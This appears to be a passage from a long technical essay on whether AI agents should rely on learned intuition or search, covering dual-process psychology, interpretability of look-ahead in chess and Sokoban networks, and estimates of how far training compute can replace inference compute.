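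Experts disagree about how near either outcome is. Fortnow does not expect to see a proof of P ≠ NP in his lifetime, by a person or a machine. Aaronson lowered his confidence that P ≠ NP from 97% to 95% after the ETH refutation, then raised it to 96% after the result on the permanent. The matrix bound followed a day later. He had never expected it to be much easier than P ≠ NP itself, and he wrote in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* (2026) that he now felt a proof of P ≠ NP was not far off. Faisal reports that Zamir was more cautious after finding the bound for element distinctness, saying as an illustration that a chance he had put at 1% the day before might now be 5%.

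An experiment could answer the practical question sooner. Researchers could collect problems that people first posed after a model's training ended and whose answers a program can check. They would compare the model's success rate with only enough tokens to write the answer to its success rate with no token limit, and repeat the comparison for each new generation of models, using new problems each time. If the gap disappeared on new problems, training would be replacing search even on problems whose answers were not in the training data. If the gap disappeared only on older problems and did not shrink on new ones, the advocates of search would be right about any agent that regularly faces new problems.

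## The case that the two-way division is not fundamental

The other three views differ on how much search an agent needs, but they all rest on the assumption that a learned policy and a search are different kinds of thing. Critics of that assumption come from psychology, where the idea of two kinds of thinking is much older, and from machine learning, where programs increasingly mix learned policies with search. If they are right, there may be no balance between two methods to find, and the useful question may be how much computation to give each case.

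### Whether the features come in two bundles

Popular accounts of dual-process theory give each system a long list of features, such as fast, effortless and error-prone for System 1, and slow, effortful and accurate for System 2. In 2009 the psychologists Gideon Keren and Yaacov Schul objected that these features do not reliably occur together. Arie Kruglanski and Gerd Gigerenzer later pointed out that six features with two possible values each can combine in $2^6 = 64$ ways, and a strict two-system theory allows only two of them.

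Melnikoff and Bargh make the most forceful case against the division in *The Insidious Number Two* (2018). They argue that nobody has ever shown that four features of a mental process (whether it is conscious, efficient, intentional and controllable) correlate. For example, a skilled typist hits each key intentionally but with little effort. They conclude that psychologists should abandon the two types. In machines, too, more effort does not always produce greater accuracy. In the fortress position that Monroe and Chalmers describe, a network's quick evaluation was more accurate than the result of Stockfish's long search.

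Evans and Stanovich (2013), in *Dual-Process Theories of Higher Cognition*, accept much of this criticism, and had already stopped using the labels System 1 and System 2. They reply that a theory needs only one feature that separates the types, and the others can be loose correlates. In their account, Type 2 processing draws heavily on working memory, the small store of what a person is currently thinking about, and can simulate possibilities without confusing them with reality. Type 1 processing is autonomous, meaning it runs whenever something triggers it, and needs no working memory. Neither speed nor accuracy is part of the definition. Quick responses are often right when a person has practised with reliable cues, but often wrong when an advertiser has arranged the cues to exploit them.

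Evans and Stanovich also answer the objection that thinking varies along a continuum. They treat the range from careful to casual rule-following as a difference of style within Type 2. Such variation is compatible with two distinct types, just as walking and running are different gaits even though each covers a range of speeds.

Melnikoff and Bargh think this defence leaves the theory without content, because if the defining feature need not correlate with speed, effort, awareness or error, then knowing that a process is Type 2 predicts nothing else about it. They also quote passages in which Evans and Stanovich still describe Type 1 processes as rapid and undemanding. These quotations are weak evidence of inconsistency, because Evans and Stanovich had said that such features are typical but not essential. It is still fair to expect the classification to predict other features of a process.

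De Neys (2021), in *On Dual- and Single-Process Models of Thinking*, recommends dropping the dispute over whether intuition and deliberation differ in kind or only in degree. No good evidence settles it, and De Neys argues that an answer would not help psychologists understand how either works. De Neys (2023), in *Advancing theorizing about fast-and-slow thinking*, criticises exclusivity, a different assumption that does have consequences. It holds that deliberation can produce some answers that intuition cannot.

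Suppose one tray holds 10 marbles, one of them red, and another holds 100, nine of them red. Drawing a red marble wins a prize. The small tray offers the better chance, 10% against 9%, but the larger number of red marbles tempts many people to choose the large tray. According to traditional dual-process theories, resisting the temptation takes deliberation because intuition can't produce the better answer. De Neys reviews experiments on logic, morality and cooperation and finds no solid ground for this assumption, called exclusivity, in any of them. The assumption also makes it hard to explain why anyone starts to deliberate, since without even an intuitive hint of the better answer, a person would have no sign that more thought is needed.

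In *Commentary on De Neys (2021)*, Dewey proposes to rescue the debate by asking what algorithm each process runs instead of listing its features. The dividing line would be the moment when a reasoner detects a conflict and commits extra resources to the problem. Dewey would count two types of process only if this commitment is all-or-nothing, rather than a smooth increase, and the algorithms that run after it differ in interesting ways from those that run before. De Neys replied, in *Analytic Engagement and the Perils of Reframing the Dual- and Single-Process Models*, that this version of the debate is likely to be as hard to test as the old one.

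The division between intuition and search is easier to test in machines, because people can read their programs. It is clear in AlphaGo Zero, where the program either starts a tree search or doesn't, and the search follows rules for selecting, expanding and averaging that have no counterpart in the network's design. It is less clear in a reasoning model. Users can often switch the model's thinking on and off, but the network produces each step of reasoning by the same operation as each word of its answer.

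The usual definitions for machines also meet the demand for predictions. They imply that extra time will help a search but not a learned policy, which is what happens in chess and Go programs. So the psychologists' criticism applies more to the names System 1 and System 2 than to the distinction between policy and search.

### Each method contains the other

A search program uses quick judgements at every step. To choose one move, AlphaGo Zero can run its network up to 1,600 times, whereas the network playing alone would run once. Most of that search consists of the network's intuitive judgements about positions that have not yet arisen.

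Every search also needs a rule for deciding which alternative to examine next. If the program made that decision by searching, the inner search would need its own rule, and so on without end, so at some level the program has to choose without searching. The rule can be as crude as trying all the moves in order, so this doesn't prove that every search needs a learned policy.

Policies also contain traces of search. Leela's developers trained its network to reproduce how often a tree search visited each move. Miłosz and colleagues point out that a network that put all its probability on one move would be heavily penalised wherever the search had spread its visits. The network's probabilities therefore come to reflect which moves a search would examine. They describe this as a distilled approximation of the search, rather than a search itself.

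Reasoning models mix intuition and search most thoroughly, since one network writes both the reasoning and the answer. Deliberation is therefore a learned policy too, whose actions include thoughts as well as answers. If one pass takes $F$ operations and the model writes $n$ tokens, it uses about $nF$ operations on the case. The model resembles a policy when $n$ is small and a search when $n$ is in the tens of thousands, with no obvious point where one becomes the other.

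The chess player built by Ruoss and colleagues is also hard to classify. It scores every legal move and plays the best one, which could count as a search one move deep. But it never works longer on a harder position, so it could equally count as a policy that takes about 30 network passes.

Defenders of the distinction can reply that a whole may have abilities its parts lack. A loop that runs a network repeatedly can return to an earlier position or continue for longer on a difficult case, while a single pass through the network can do neither. AlphaGo Zero played far better with search than with its network alone, even though the network's weights were the same. For language models, Merrill and Sabharwal's results suggest that taking more steps can let an agent do things it otherwise could not do at all.

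This is a good reply, but it supports a somewhat different division from the usual one, between one pass and many. Following the swapped cups step by step takes many passes, as a tree search does, but it is not a search.

### Look-ahead inside a single pass

Even a single pass through a network may not be pure intuition, because earlier layers could work out future moves for later layers to use. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner et al., 2024) gave the first evidence that this happens in Leela's network when it plays without search.

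Jenner and colleagues chose tactical puzzles with a single best line, in which the right move is hard to find without seeing what follows. Move 1 is the player's move, move 2 is the opponent's reply, and move 3 is the player's next move. The network calculates a move's probability from the squares where it begins and ends, so the researchers guessed that it also stores information about future moves on the squares those moves would use.

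Jenner and colleagues tested this with activation patching, which involves running the network on a puzzle, overwriting part of its internal state with values from an altered version of the position, and measuring how much less likely the right answer becomes. Overwriting the square where move 3 would end had an unusually large effect, although the network's task was only to choose move 1. They also found attention heads (components that pass information between squares) that carry information from the end square of move 3 back to that of move 1. A probe, a small separate model trained to read the network's internal state, identified move 3 with 92% accuracy. A successful probe shows only that the information is present, so the evidence that the network's choice depends on it comes from patching.

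*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended this work and found that the network can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead. The paper also found evidence that the network represents several possible lines instead of only one. How the network looks ahead varies greatly from position to position.

A rough calculation shows how selective such look-ahead must be. With 30 legal moves at each turn, there are about 22 billion sequences of seven moves. One pass of a network with 191 million parameters, like Monroe and colleagues' Chessformer, takes about

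$$2 \times 191{,}000{,}000 \times 64 \approx 24 \text{ billion}$$

arithmetic operations, if it uses each parameter once per square for a multiplication and an addition. That is about one operation per sequence, far too few to work out even a single move in each. The network can only follow a few lines, and something it has already learned must pick them out.

Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, followed the computation through all of BT4, a Leela network. They replaced its layers with approximations made of many features, only a few of which are active at a time, so that people could interpret each one. One feature marks squares from which an enemy rook or queen could soon give check, and that description fitted 98.3% of the activations they examined. They then removed features one at a time, recorded how the probability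 of a given move changed, and linked the features that influenced one another into a pathway for that move.

The pathways for different candidate moves ran largely in parallel and gradually converged on the squares where each move begins and ends, which resembles weighing several alternatives at once. In one position, however, White could give checkmate immediately with the queen, and the network gave that move a probability of only 28.8%, compared with 35.8% for a pawn capture and 26.1% for another queen move. Lin and colleagues traced the error to features that gave too much weight to a defensive role of White's pawn on g2. The network is therefore less reliable than even a search one move deep, which would always find this mate by trying every legal move.

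The network sometimes ranks the winning move first in its middle layers but ends up choosing another. Sandmann and colleagues (2025) studied these "forgotten" puzzles in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, repeating the tests of Jenner and colleagues to see whether look-ahead had failed. They concluded that look-ahead still worked but learned preferences overrode it. Miłosz and colleagues report that the replacement is typically a safer positional move, and that intervening against this late preference for safety restored most of the suppressed wins.

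This finding partly supports the distinction between search and intuition, even though it might seem to undermine it. It suggests that one pass can contain both a calculation about future moves and a habitual preference, and that the two can disagree. The division may then exist within a network as well as between a network and the program around it.

Stronger evidence of internal planning comes from Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets and one wrong push can make a level impossible. In 2019, Guez and colleagues at DeepMind trained a recurrent network with no built-in planning procedure to play it. The network solved more levels when they let it run for a few extra steps before moving. Taufeeque and colleagues (2024) found that such a network sometimes walks in circles in difficult levels, which gives it extra steps of computation. They also trained probes to predict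 its later actions, and could change those actions by editing its internal state along the directions the probes found.

Bush and colleagues (2025) watched plans form inside a network of the same design. The process looked like a search running forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets at the same time. During training, these plans appeared at about the same stage as the network's ability to benefit from extra steps.

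Whether any of this is search depends on the definition. In a narrow sense, a network searches if it represents several courses of action, works out where each leads and chooses by comparing the outcomes. The Sokoban networks nearly meet this definition, and their performance improves with more computing time, as a search's would. Leela's network clearly represents future moves and uses them, but the evidence that it compares the outcomes of different lines is much weaker. It could represent future moves without comparing lines, just as a player who recognises a familiar mating pattern knows the third move without working it out. Because Jenner and colleagues picked puzzles that favour look-ahead, their results can't show how often the network relies on it in ordinary positions.

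Search can also be defined more broadly, as a general method that accepts many different goals and returns a plan for each. Under this definition, listing actions and checking their consequences is just the crudest kind of search, and people working on hard problems mostly do something else, such as splitting the problem into parts or finding an analogy. None of these networks shows a general ability to plan for different goals. The chess network of Mészáros and colleagues came last at Horde, where the goal is different, and the Sokoban networks have only had one goal.

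### Learning while in use

An agent can also learn during use, keeping part of what it finds in one case for later ones. A fixed policy does not change from case to case, and an ordinary search discards its results once it has an answer.

The potential saving is large. Suppose a search takes 1,001 units of compute, a learned answer takes 1 and storing a new skill takes 5,000. If a type of problem turns up 50 times, searching every time takes 50,050 units, while searching once, learning the result and then using it takes 6,050. An agent that tried to prepare instead, without knowing which of 1,000 types it would meet, would spend about 6 million units on learning them all. (The example assumes that one solved case is enough to learn from, which is optimistic for current networks.)

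A thought experiment from a debate about AI safety is meant to show that nothing else can replace such learning. Suppose AlphaZero is trained to a chess rating of 2,500, about grandmaster level, and every stage of its progress is recorded. A general-purpose network is then trained on that record, its weights are frozen, and it has to continue the improvement by inference alone. The proponent is confident that it could not reach 3,500. By the Elo formula, a player rated 2,500 would score about one point in every 317 games against a player rated 3,500. The proponent compares AlphaZero's later progress to the expertise a person builds over weeks and months, and thinks that language models, with their weights fixed, can match only what people work out in seconds.

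This matters for safety because some people hope that an agent trained purely to imitate humans would behave as humans do. If such an agent also has to learn on the job, whatever drives the new learning could change its behaviour. For example, if a Pac-Man player were trained to imitate people who are kind to the ghosts, further training to maximise the score would soon make it stop being kind to them.

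One reply is that a tree search is only an algorithm, and a language model can write out any algorithm step by step. It could write down a Go position with an estimated value for each point, then the positions after its 14 most promising moves and the 14 best replies to each. That makes 196 positions, which at about 1,000 tokens each would nearly fill a context window of 200,000 tokens. The model could then use the later estimates to revise its first ones, as AlphaZero does. In this proposal, however, the model then adjusts its weights to match the revised estimates, so it still learns. A separate search program may therefore be unnecessary, but whether learning is also unnecessary remains an open question.

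Another participant replied that a future imitation learner might succeed with frozen weights if it could learn from a much longer history. It would need AlphaZero's game simulator and would have to play about as many games as AlphaZero did. At 1,000 tokens per position and 200 moves per game, the 25,000 games in one round of AlphaGo Zero's training come to 5 billion tokens, not counting any look-ahead. The model would have to condense all this into useful notes. If it managed to, it would be learning during use in every sense that matters, and the only difference from updating its weights would be that it kept the results in text.

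The thought experiment also needs a qualification missing from both replies. Search can make an agent much stronger without changing its weights, as it did for AlphaGo Zero. A network that had learned to write out a good search before its weights were frozen might play far above 2,500 on its first day. But it could not carry what it learned in one game into the next unless it kept notes. The main difference between learning during use and search is therefore that the benefits of learning accumulate.

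Learning during use is not clearly a third method. AlphaGo Zero already searched, trained on the results and searched again, and DeepMind called that training. Running the same loop after the agent is deployed changes when it learns and which cases it learns from, but at any moment the agent is still using a policy, a search or both. Learning during use does undermine the idea that training ends before use begins, and it adds a decision about when to update the weights.

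### Computation per case

The four arguments weaken the claim that intuition and search are two natural kinds, but they all leave one quantity intact, the amount of computation an agent uses on a case after it arises. A policy that answers in one pass uses little, a tree search or a long chain of reasoning uses much more, and programs now exist at many points in between.

Much of the original problem can then be stated without naming two methods. Let $T$ be the computation spent in training, $\kappa$ the average computation per case and $N$ the number of cases. Let $L(T,\kappa)$ be the average loss from imperfect answers, measured in units of computation. The agent's designer wants to minimise

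$$T + N\big[\kappa + L(T,\kappa)\big].$$

An extra unit of training is worthwhile if it reduces the total loss over all $N$ cases by more than one unit. With a million cases, a reduction of just over a millionth of a unit per case is enough. An extra unit of computation on every case has to reduce the average loss by more than one unit. Agents must always search unless the best $\kappa$ eventually falls to the amount used by a single pass and stays there. If an agent learns during use, computation on one case also reduces the loss on later ones, so part of it belongs to $T$.

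How an agent uses its computation can matter far more than how much it uses. In the Hex experiments, adding a network to a plain search improved it far more than doubling its simulations did. "Policy" and "search" are still convenient names for two ways of using computation, although they describe AlphaGo Zero well and a reasoning model rather poorly.

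## How much training replaces how much search

How much an agent should compute per case depends on how much of that computation training can replace. The exchange rate is the amount of test-time compute that a given increase in training compute replaces at equal performance. There is a good measurement of this rate for one board game, but estimates for language models disagree, partly because they cover different kinds of training and different ways of searching.

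### An exchange rate for Hex

*Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021) uses Hex because the board size determines the game's difficulty. Jones trained about 200 AlphaZero-style programs on boards from 3 × 3 to 9 × 9, with networks of many sizes, and saved snapshots throughout training. The snapshots played one another to establish ratings, and the best also played MoHex, a program that plays perfectly on boards of these sizes. All the training took about 500 GPU-hours, little enough for one researcher to do a thorough study.

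Between random play and perfect play, every tenfold increase in training compute added about 500 Elo points. Adding one row and one column to the board multiplied the training compute needed for perfect play by about seven.

Those results all used a search tree of 64 nodes per move, where a node is one position in the tree. Jones then took some of the 9 × 9 snapshots and varied the tree from 1 node to 512. A lightly trained program with a large tree could match a heavily trained one with a small tree. Each tenfold increase in training compute cut the test-time compute needed for the same strength by a factor of about fifteen. This held until the tree had shrunk to one node, which meant the program was no longer searching.

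Jones had expected improving play to take much less compute at test time than in training, and was surprised that one could so easily replace the other. Jones's eventual explanation was that a search has to find a good move in only one position, while training has to improve play across the whole distribution of positions. The rule also describes multiplicative changes in compute, so the absolute amounts can differ greatly. The largest 9 × 9 runs used about 10<sup>17</sup> operations, so the last tenfold increase in training added about 90 quadrillion operations to save far fewer on each move. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how many moves the program will play.

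### The best split between training and use

A short derivation, meant only as an illustration, shows what this rate would imply for an agent's budget if it held exactly and at every scale. Let $T$ be the training compute and $N$ the number of decisions the agent will make. For a fixed quality of play, suppose each decision takes

$$K\,T^{-g}$$

units of test-time compute, where $K$ depends on the game and on how well the agent has to play it. Multiplying $T$ by 10 divides this cost by $10^g$. In Hex that factor is 15, so $g = \log_{10} 15 \approx 1.18$. The designer wants to minimise the total,

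$$T + N K\,T^{-g}.$$

Setting the derivative with respect to $T$ to zero gives $1 = g N K\,T^{-g-1}$, and multiplying both sides by $T$ gives

$$T = g \cdot N K\,T^{-g}.$$

The right-hand side is $g$ times the agent's total test-time compute. Training should therefore get $g = 1.18$ units of compute for every unit used at test time, so test-time compute should be $1/(1+g)$, or 46%, of the budget.

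Neither $K$ nor $N$ affects that share. A harder game needs more of both kinds of compute in the same proportion. A better training method, including one that a self-improving system found, would lower $K$ but would not change the share unless it also changed $g$.

The amount of search per decision does change, however. With 100 times as many decisions to make, the best plan uses 8.3 times as much training and a twelfth as much search on each decision. If every node takes the same amount of computation, going from 512 nodes per move down to one takes about 200 times as much training, which becomes worthwhile once the agent has about 100,000 times as many decisions to make. So the split of the total budget can stay constant while search per decision shrinks as an agent gets more use.

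*Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training*, from the research group Epoch AI, proves a general version of this result. If $\beta$ orders of magnitude of training compute replace $\alpha$ orders of magnitude of inference compute (the compute used to run the trained model), total compute is lowest when a fraction $\alpha/(\alpha+\beta)$ goes to training and $\beta/(\alpha+\beta)$ to inference. For example, if $\alpha = \beta = 1$, a company that uses 1 unit of compute on training and 100 on inference could get the same quality by using 10 units on each, which would reduce the total from 101 units to 20.

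The analysis began with the observation that a year of token generation at OpenAI took about as much compute as training a model. Sam Altman had said that OpenAI generated about 100 billion tokens a day, or some 36 trillion a year. Training a model at the time took roughly 10 trillion tokens, at about three times the compute per token. This similarity is weak support for the analysis, since the figures are rough and a company also sets its budgets for commercial reasons.

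### Where the constant split breaks down

The most obvious limit is the one-node floor. Once an agent has cut its search to a single pass per decision, more training can't reduce its test-time compute per decision any further. Total test-time compute then grows in proportion to the number of decisions and takes up more than 46% of the budget, although none of it goes to search.

The rate can also fail well before the floor. Epoch AI's *Train once deploy many* puts the range over which the two kinds of compute trade off at often a few orders of magnitude. Epoch AI lists the widest ranges that Pablo Villalobos and David Atkinson found for different techniques in 2023, here converted from orders of magnitude into factors:

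| Technique | Largest change in training compute | Largest change in inference compute |
|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo tree search in games | 40× | 40× |
| Repeated sampling with a cheap check | 1,000× | 1,000,000× |
| Repeated sampling with an expensive check | 10× | 28× |
| Training a smaller model for longer | 16× | 5× |
| Removing parts of a network | about 10× | about 10× |

For tree search, the range over which training and search can replace each other suddenly closes as a program approaches perfect play. The exchange rates also differ greatly by technique. When checking an answer takes little compute, each tenfold increase in training replaces about a hundredfold increase in sampling over the full range, and the formula assigns a third of the budget to test-time compute. For smaller models trained longer, that share is 63%.

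The shares are fairly insensitive to $g$. One budget would be more than ten times the other only if $g$ were below 0.1 or above 10, and none of these techniques has a $g$ near either value. The formula uses only the rate near the agent's current budget, so the same rate doesn't have to hold over many orders of magnitude. But it assumes that the designer knows in advance how many decisions the agent will face, and that a unit of computation costs the same in training as in use.

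Jones measured the rate at which training replaces search in one small game with perfectly known rules and quick feedback. Even in another board game, the gain from search may not follow a single straight line.

### What more search adds in chess

Braun (2026), in *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess*, trained an AlphaZero-style chess engine from random play in two and a half days on a single machine with eight graphics processors, at a rental price of $43.20. The finished network has 6.32 million parameters. Braun then kept it fixed and changed only how long it searched:

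| Searches per move | Elo rating | Gain over the row above |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,658 | |
| 100 | 2,456 | 798 |
| 1,000 | 2,925 | 469 |
| 10,000 | 3,114 | 189 |
| 100,000 | 3,251 | 137 |

Braun estimates that the deepest search took under five seconds a move. Each rating has a margin of error of about 50 points either way, and the lower ratings also depend on the opponent. For example, the engine with 100 searches scored 2,328 instead of 2,456 against a different setting of Stockfish. These errors are much too small to explain the shrinking gains.

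Parallel search introduced a second, small distortion. To save time, the engine examined 4 positions at once in the 10,000-search games and 16 at once in the deepest ones, so it chose each position without the results still pending from others. Braun estimated a loss of about 6 Elo points each time the number of positions examined at once doubled, with a wide margin of error. Going from 4 to 16 may therefore have removed around 13 of the points that the last tenfold increase in search would otherwise have added.

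As the return on search falls, the amount of search that a given increase in training can replace changes, unless the return on training falls at the same rate. For example, if a tenfold increase in training always added 300 points (an invented figure), it would match about a 4-fold increase in search in the range from 100 to 1,000 searches, and about a 150-fold increase in the range from 10,000 to 100,000. In this engine, the return on training also fell. Braun found that the gains from continued training levelled off, and expects more training to add only tens of points without a change in method.

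Braun also distilled the engine into a student network with about 470,000 parameters, 13.4 times fewer than the full network. The student searches, unlike the chess network of Ruoss and colleagues, which had to play without looking ahead. It reached a rating of 2,697 with 10,000 searches and 2,873 with 100,000. The second rating took a hundred times as many searches and about 7.5 times as much network arithmetic as the full network used with 1,000 searches. It is still slightly below the full network's rating, though the error margins overlap.

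How far an earlier student of about the same size trailed its larger teacher depended on whether the two were given equal searches, time or arithmetic. At 64 searches each, the student trailed by 291 points. When Braun gave both networks the same amount of time, the student got 186 searches to the teacher's 64 and still trailed by 166 points. It drew level only at 850 searches, when both did the same amount of network arithmetic. Doing the same arithmetic took the student longer, because running the tree and moving data take time whatever the size of the network.

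### Larger models or more attempts

Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally*, were the first to compare using compute for training language models with using it when they answer, keeping total compute equal. They trained a small version of Google's PaLM 2 to revise its own answers to school competition problems. In other experiments, they trained a verifier (a model that scores solutions) and searched for the steps it rated highest. They compared both methods with a model that had about 14 times as many parameters and answered only once.

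A model with 14 times the parameters takes 14 times the compute to train on the same data and 14 times the compute per token to run. How much extra thinking the small model could have for the same total depended on how much use the models would get. Let $M$ be the ratio of sizes and $R$ the number of tokens generated in use divided by the number read in training. The small model's inference compute can then grow by a factor of

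$$M + \frac{3(M-1)}{R}.$$

The 3 appears because training a model takes about three times as much computation per token as running it. Snell and colleagues tried three values of $R$. With $M = 14$, the factor is about 258 at $R = 0.16$, 63 at $R = 0.79$ and 16 at $R = 22$.

The small model with extra thinking generally won on easy and medium problems, or when $R$ was low. The larger model won on the hardest problems, where more thinking helped very little, and often when $R$ was high. Snell and colleagues concluded that the two kinds of compute are not exchangeable one for one. Their comparison somewhat favors the small model because it left out the compute used to judge each question's difficulty, which took 2,048 sampled answers per question. In a mathematical model from *Demystifying LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025), extra sampling likewise beats extra training when the judge that picks the answer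 is good and the task is easy enough, and the advantage shrinks as the task gets harder.

PaLM 2 predates reasoning models, so these figures are now mainly of historical interest. They also come from an analysis that treated the models as fixed. A developer who knows that a model will make many attempts at each problem may do better to train a different model.

### Training a model to be sampled many times

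Roberts, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal*, put both decisions into one calculation, which they call Train-to-Test scaling. A model with $N$ parameters (no longer the number of decisions) that trains on $D$ tokens takes about $6ND$ operations to train. Drawing $k$ samples takes about $2Nk$ operations for each token position. Given a limit on each amount, they look for the combination of $N$, $D$ and $k$ with the lowest predicted loss,

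$$L = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}} + \frac{G}{k^{\gamma}}.$$

The constants come from fitting the formula to real models. Here $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are unrelated to the exponents in Epoch AI's proof. The first three terms are the standard "Chinchilla" law, named after a 2022 model. The law implies an optimum of about 20 training tokens per parameter. The last term adds repeated sampling, which gives a new reason to prefer a small model, because halving $N$ doubles the number of samples the same inference budget allows.

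Roberts and colleagues fitted the formula to 106 saved models with between 5 million and 901 million parameters, including 21 that they trained far beyond the usual point. A second method, which models accuracy directly, also led to the conclusion that a much smaller model should be trained for much longer. They then compared actual models at equal training and inference budgets, and the small, long-trained models scored higher on all eight tasks than those that followed the standard rule. On LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, a model with 37 million parameters scored 49.9%, while the best model that followed the standard rule scored 27.3% with 455 million parameters. The budgets imply that the small model was trained on about 115 billion tokens and sampled 27 times per question, while the larger one was trained on 9 billion and sampled twice.

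Fine-tuning for particular tasks reduced the advantage of extreme overtraining but didn't remove it. The largest model in the study is tiny by current standards, and on some tasks every model scored close to zero. On one set of school science questions, the higher score was 0.14% and the lower was 0.07%.

Roberts and colleagues found that the training and inference budgets have to be planned together. A model built to answer once and one built to answer 27 times should have different sizes, even if their training takes the same amount of compute. This result doesn't show how much inference compute a given amount of training can replace, because they fixed the two budgets separately and never traded one for the other.

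All of these scores are pass@k, so they assume that something can recognise a right answer. Suppose a model answers correctly one time in ten. The chance that at least one of 27 independent answers is right is $1 - 0.9^{27}$, or 94%. If a program can test each answer, as is often possible for code or formal proofs, the agent can succeed 94% of the time. If the agent can't tell which answers are right and picks one at random, it still succeeds 10% of the time. Taking the most common answer helps only when the right answer is the most common.

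So the same training can replace a great deal of sampling or none, depending on the checker. A user who wants the last word of an unseen passage has no way to check it, so the LAMBADA result measures whether the right word is among the samples more than whether the user would get it. In the ranges from Villalobos and Atkinson, an expensive check likewise reduces the largest possible trade from a factor of a million in inference compute to a factor of 28.

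### Reinforcement learning and longer thinking

In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Toby Ord estimated in November 2025 that developers of reasoning models need about 10,000 times more reinforcement learning to match the gain from 100 times more inference compute.

The estimate comes mostly from two charts of accuracy on the AIME mathematics competition that OpenAI published with o1, its first reasoning model. A hundredfold increase in thinking time raised accuracy from about 20% to about 80%, while a hundredfold increase in reinforcement learning raised it from about 33% to about 66%. On the charts' logarithmic scale, the training line is roughly half as steep, so the same gain in accuracy takes about twice as many orders of magnitude of training as of thinking time. A later chart for o1 and its successor o3 shows accuracy rising from 26% to 88% over a ten-thousandfold increase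 in training.

The figure of 10,000 is rounded. The percentages for o1 imply about 4,300, and those for o3 about 7,400. Ord also found that o3, after ten times as much reinforcement learning as o1, needed about a third as many tokens for the same score, which is consistent with that figure. A similar comparison between o3 and GPT-5 adds little because it depends on a guess that GPT-5 had ten times as much reinforcement learning as o3.

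Ten times as much reinforcement learning replaces only about three times as much inference, so $g$, in the notation used for Hex, is 0.5. This trade could still be worthwhile while reinforcement learning was a tiny part of training. On Ord's illustrative figures, the tenfold increase from o1 to o3 raised total training compute by about 9%, from 1.01 to 1.1 times the initial training, and cut the tokens required by two-thirds. Measured against all training compute, that step has a $g$ of about 13. Once reinforcement learning uses as much compute as the initial training, another tenfold increase multiplies the total by 5.5 for the same reduction in tokens, and $g$ drops to about 0.7. Ord took a chart from xAI as a sign that its Grok 4 model already used that much reinforcement learning.

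*Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling*, also by Ord, compares Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 with the earlier model it was probably built on. Part of the improvement appears when both models write equally long answers, and the rest comes from writing up to 30 times as much. Longer thinking accounted for 82% of the gain on one set of mathematics problems, 63% on a science test and 92% on a practice version of the AIME. This split somewhat understates training's contribution, because reinforcement learning taught the model to use the extra length, and without it the additional tokens might have helped far less.

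Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (February 2026) accepts much of this. It agrees that more inference is often the more efficient choice for problems a model can already solve with enough thinking, and that the gains from reinforcement learning come largely through longer outputs. It objects that the data behind the 10,000 figure are thin, because the o1 charts have few points and OpenAI removed the numbers from the axes. The complaint about the axes is weaker, since Ord had found a later version of the charts that labels the relative scale.

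A stronger objection is that the slope depends on the training method. Epoch AI cites a study in which a newer reinforcement-learning method improved more than twice as fast per tenfold increase in compute as an older one, GRPO. Ord's asymmetry comes entirely from a twofold difference in slope. If the newer slope carried over to large models, 100 times more reinforcement learning would help about as much as 100 times more inference. The study used much less compute than o1 or o3, so nobody outside the companies knows whether the slope carries over. OpenAI also had little reason to make reinforcement learning efficient while it accounted for so little of the cost.

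The reply also argues that the price of long reasoning falls quickly. Reaching about 27% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, took 43 million output tokens with o4-mini in April 2025 and about 5 million with GPT-5.2 that December. Each GPT-5.2 token had a higher price, so the total cost fell threefold in those eight months. Epoch AI puts the general trend at very roughly five- to tenfold a year. Some of the fall comes from better chips, which reduce the price of both training and inference and so don't change the exchange rate between them. But some comes from training small models on the reasoning of large ones and from teaching models to reason more briefly, and there training is replacing search on problems that once needed a lot of it. Ord's point can still be true, because it is about the hardest problems at any given time.

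### Rates across different models and tasks

In *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, Ruiloba Portilla (2026) used the scores of many published models to estimate how much inference compute can replace training compute, taking training as a whole. The aim was to find out whether a legal limit on training compute would still limit what models can do if users could compensate by letting them think longer. Ruiloba Portilla estimated that offsetting a tenfold cut in training compute takes about 25 times as much inference compute (1.4 orders of magnitude).

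That figure looks too high for the data behind it. On a test of graduate-level science questions, models from the lower band of training compute needed 1.6 million tokens to match what models with ten times the training did with 111,300. The ratio is about 14, not 25, and is close to Jones's 15 in Hex. The 14 and the 25 are also ratios of tokens, and a model with less training is usually smaller and uses less compute per token. If model size grows as the square root of training compute, as the Chinchilla law implies, the smaller model uses about a third as much compute per token, so the ratio in compute is only about 4.5. Heavily trained models also tend to be newer and to benefit from better methods, which makes the effect of training harder to isolate.

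Even so, the estimates imply fairly similar budgets:

| Source of the rate | Inference replaced by 10× training | Test-time share at the best split |
|---|---|---|
| Jones, Hex | 15× | 46% |
| Ruiloba Portilla, as stated | 25× | 42% |
| Ruiloba Portilla, recalculated in compute | about 4.5× | 60% |
| Ord, reinforcement learning only | about 3× | 67% |

If the steeper slope that Epoch AI cites applied to large models, the last row would become 10× and 50%. The argument over reinforcement learning therefore matters much more for how fast AI systems will improve than for how their developers should divide a budget.

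A single rate still conceals large differences between tasks. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, from the UK's AI Security Institute and two universities, gave recent models far more tokens than evaluators usually allow. The next table shows the average gain over the usual budget. Because the increases in budget differed so much, the last column converts each gain to a rate per tenfold increase:

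| Benchmark | Tokens, usual → extended | Gain in points | Gain per tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 1 million → 10 million | 11.7 | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 → 5 million | 11.9 | 6.3 |
| TerminalBench (computer tasks) | 7.3 million → 10 million | 1.3 | about 9 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software repairs) | 16 million → 30 million | 0.3 | about 1 |
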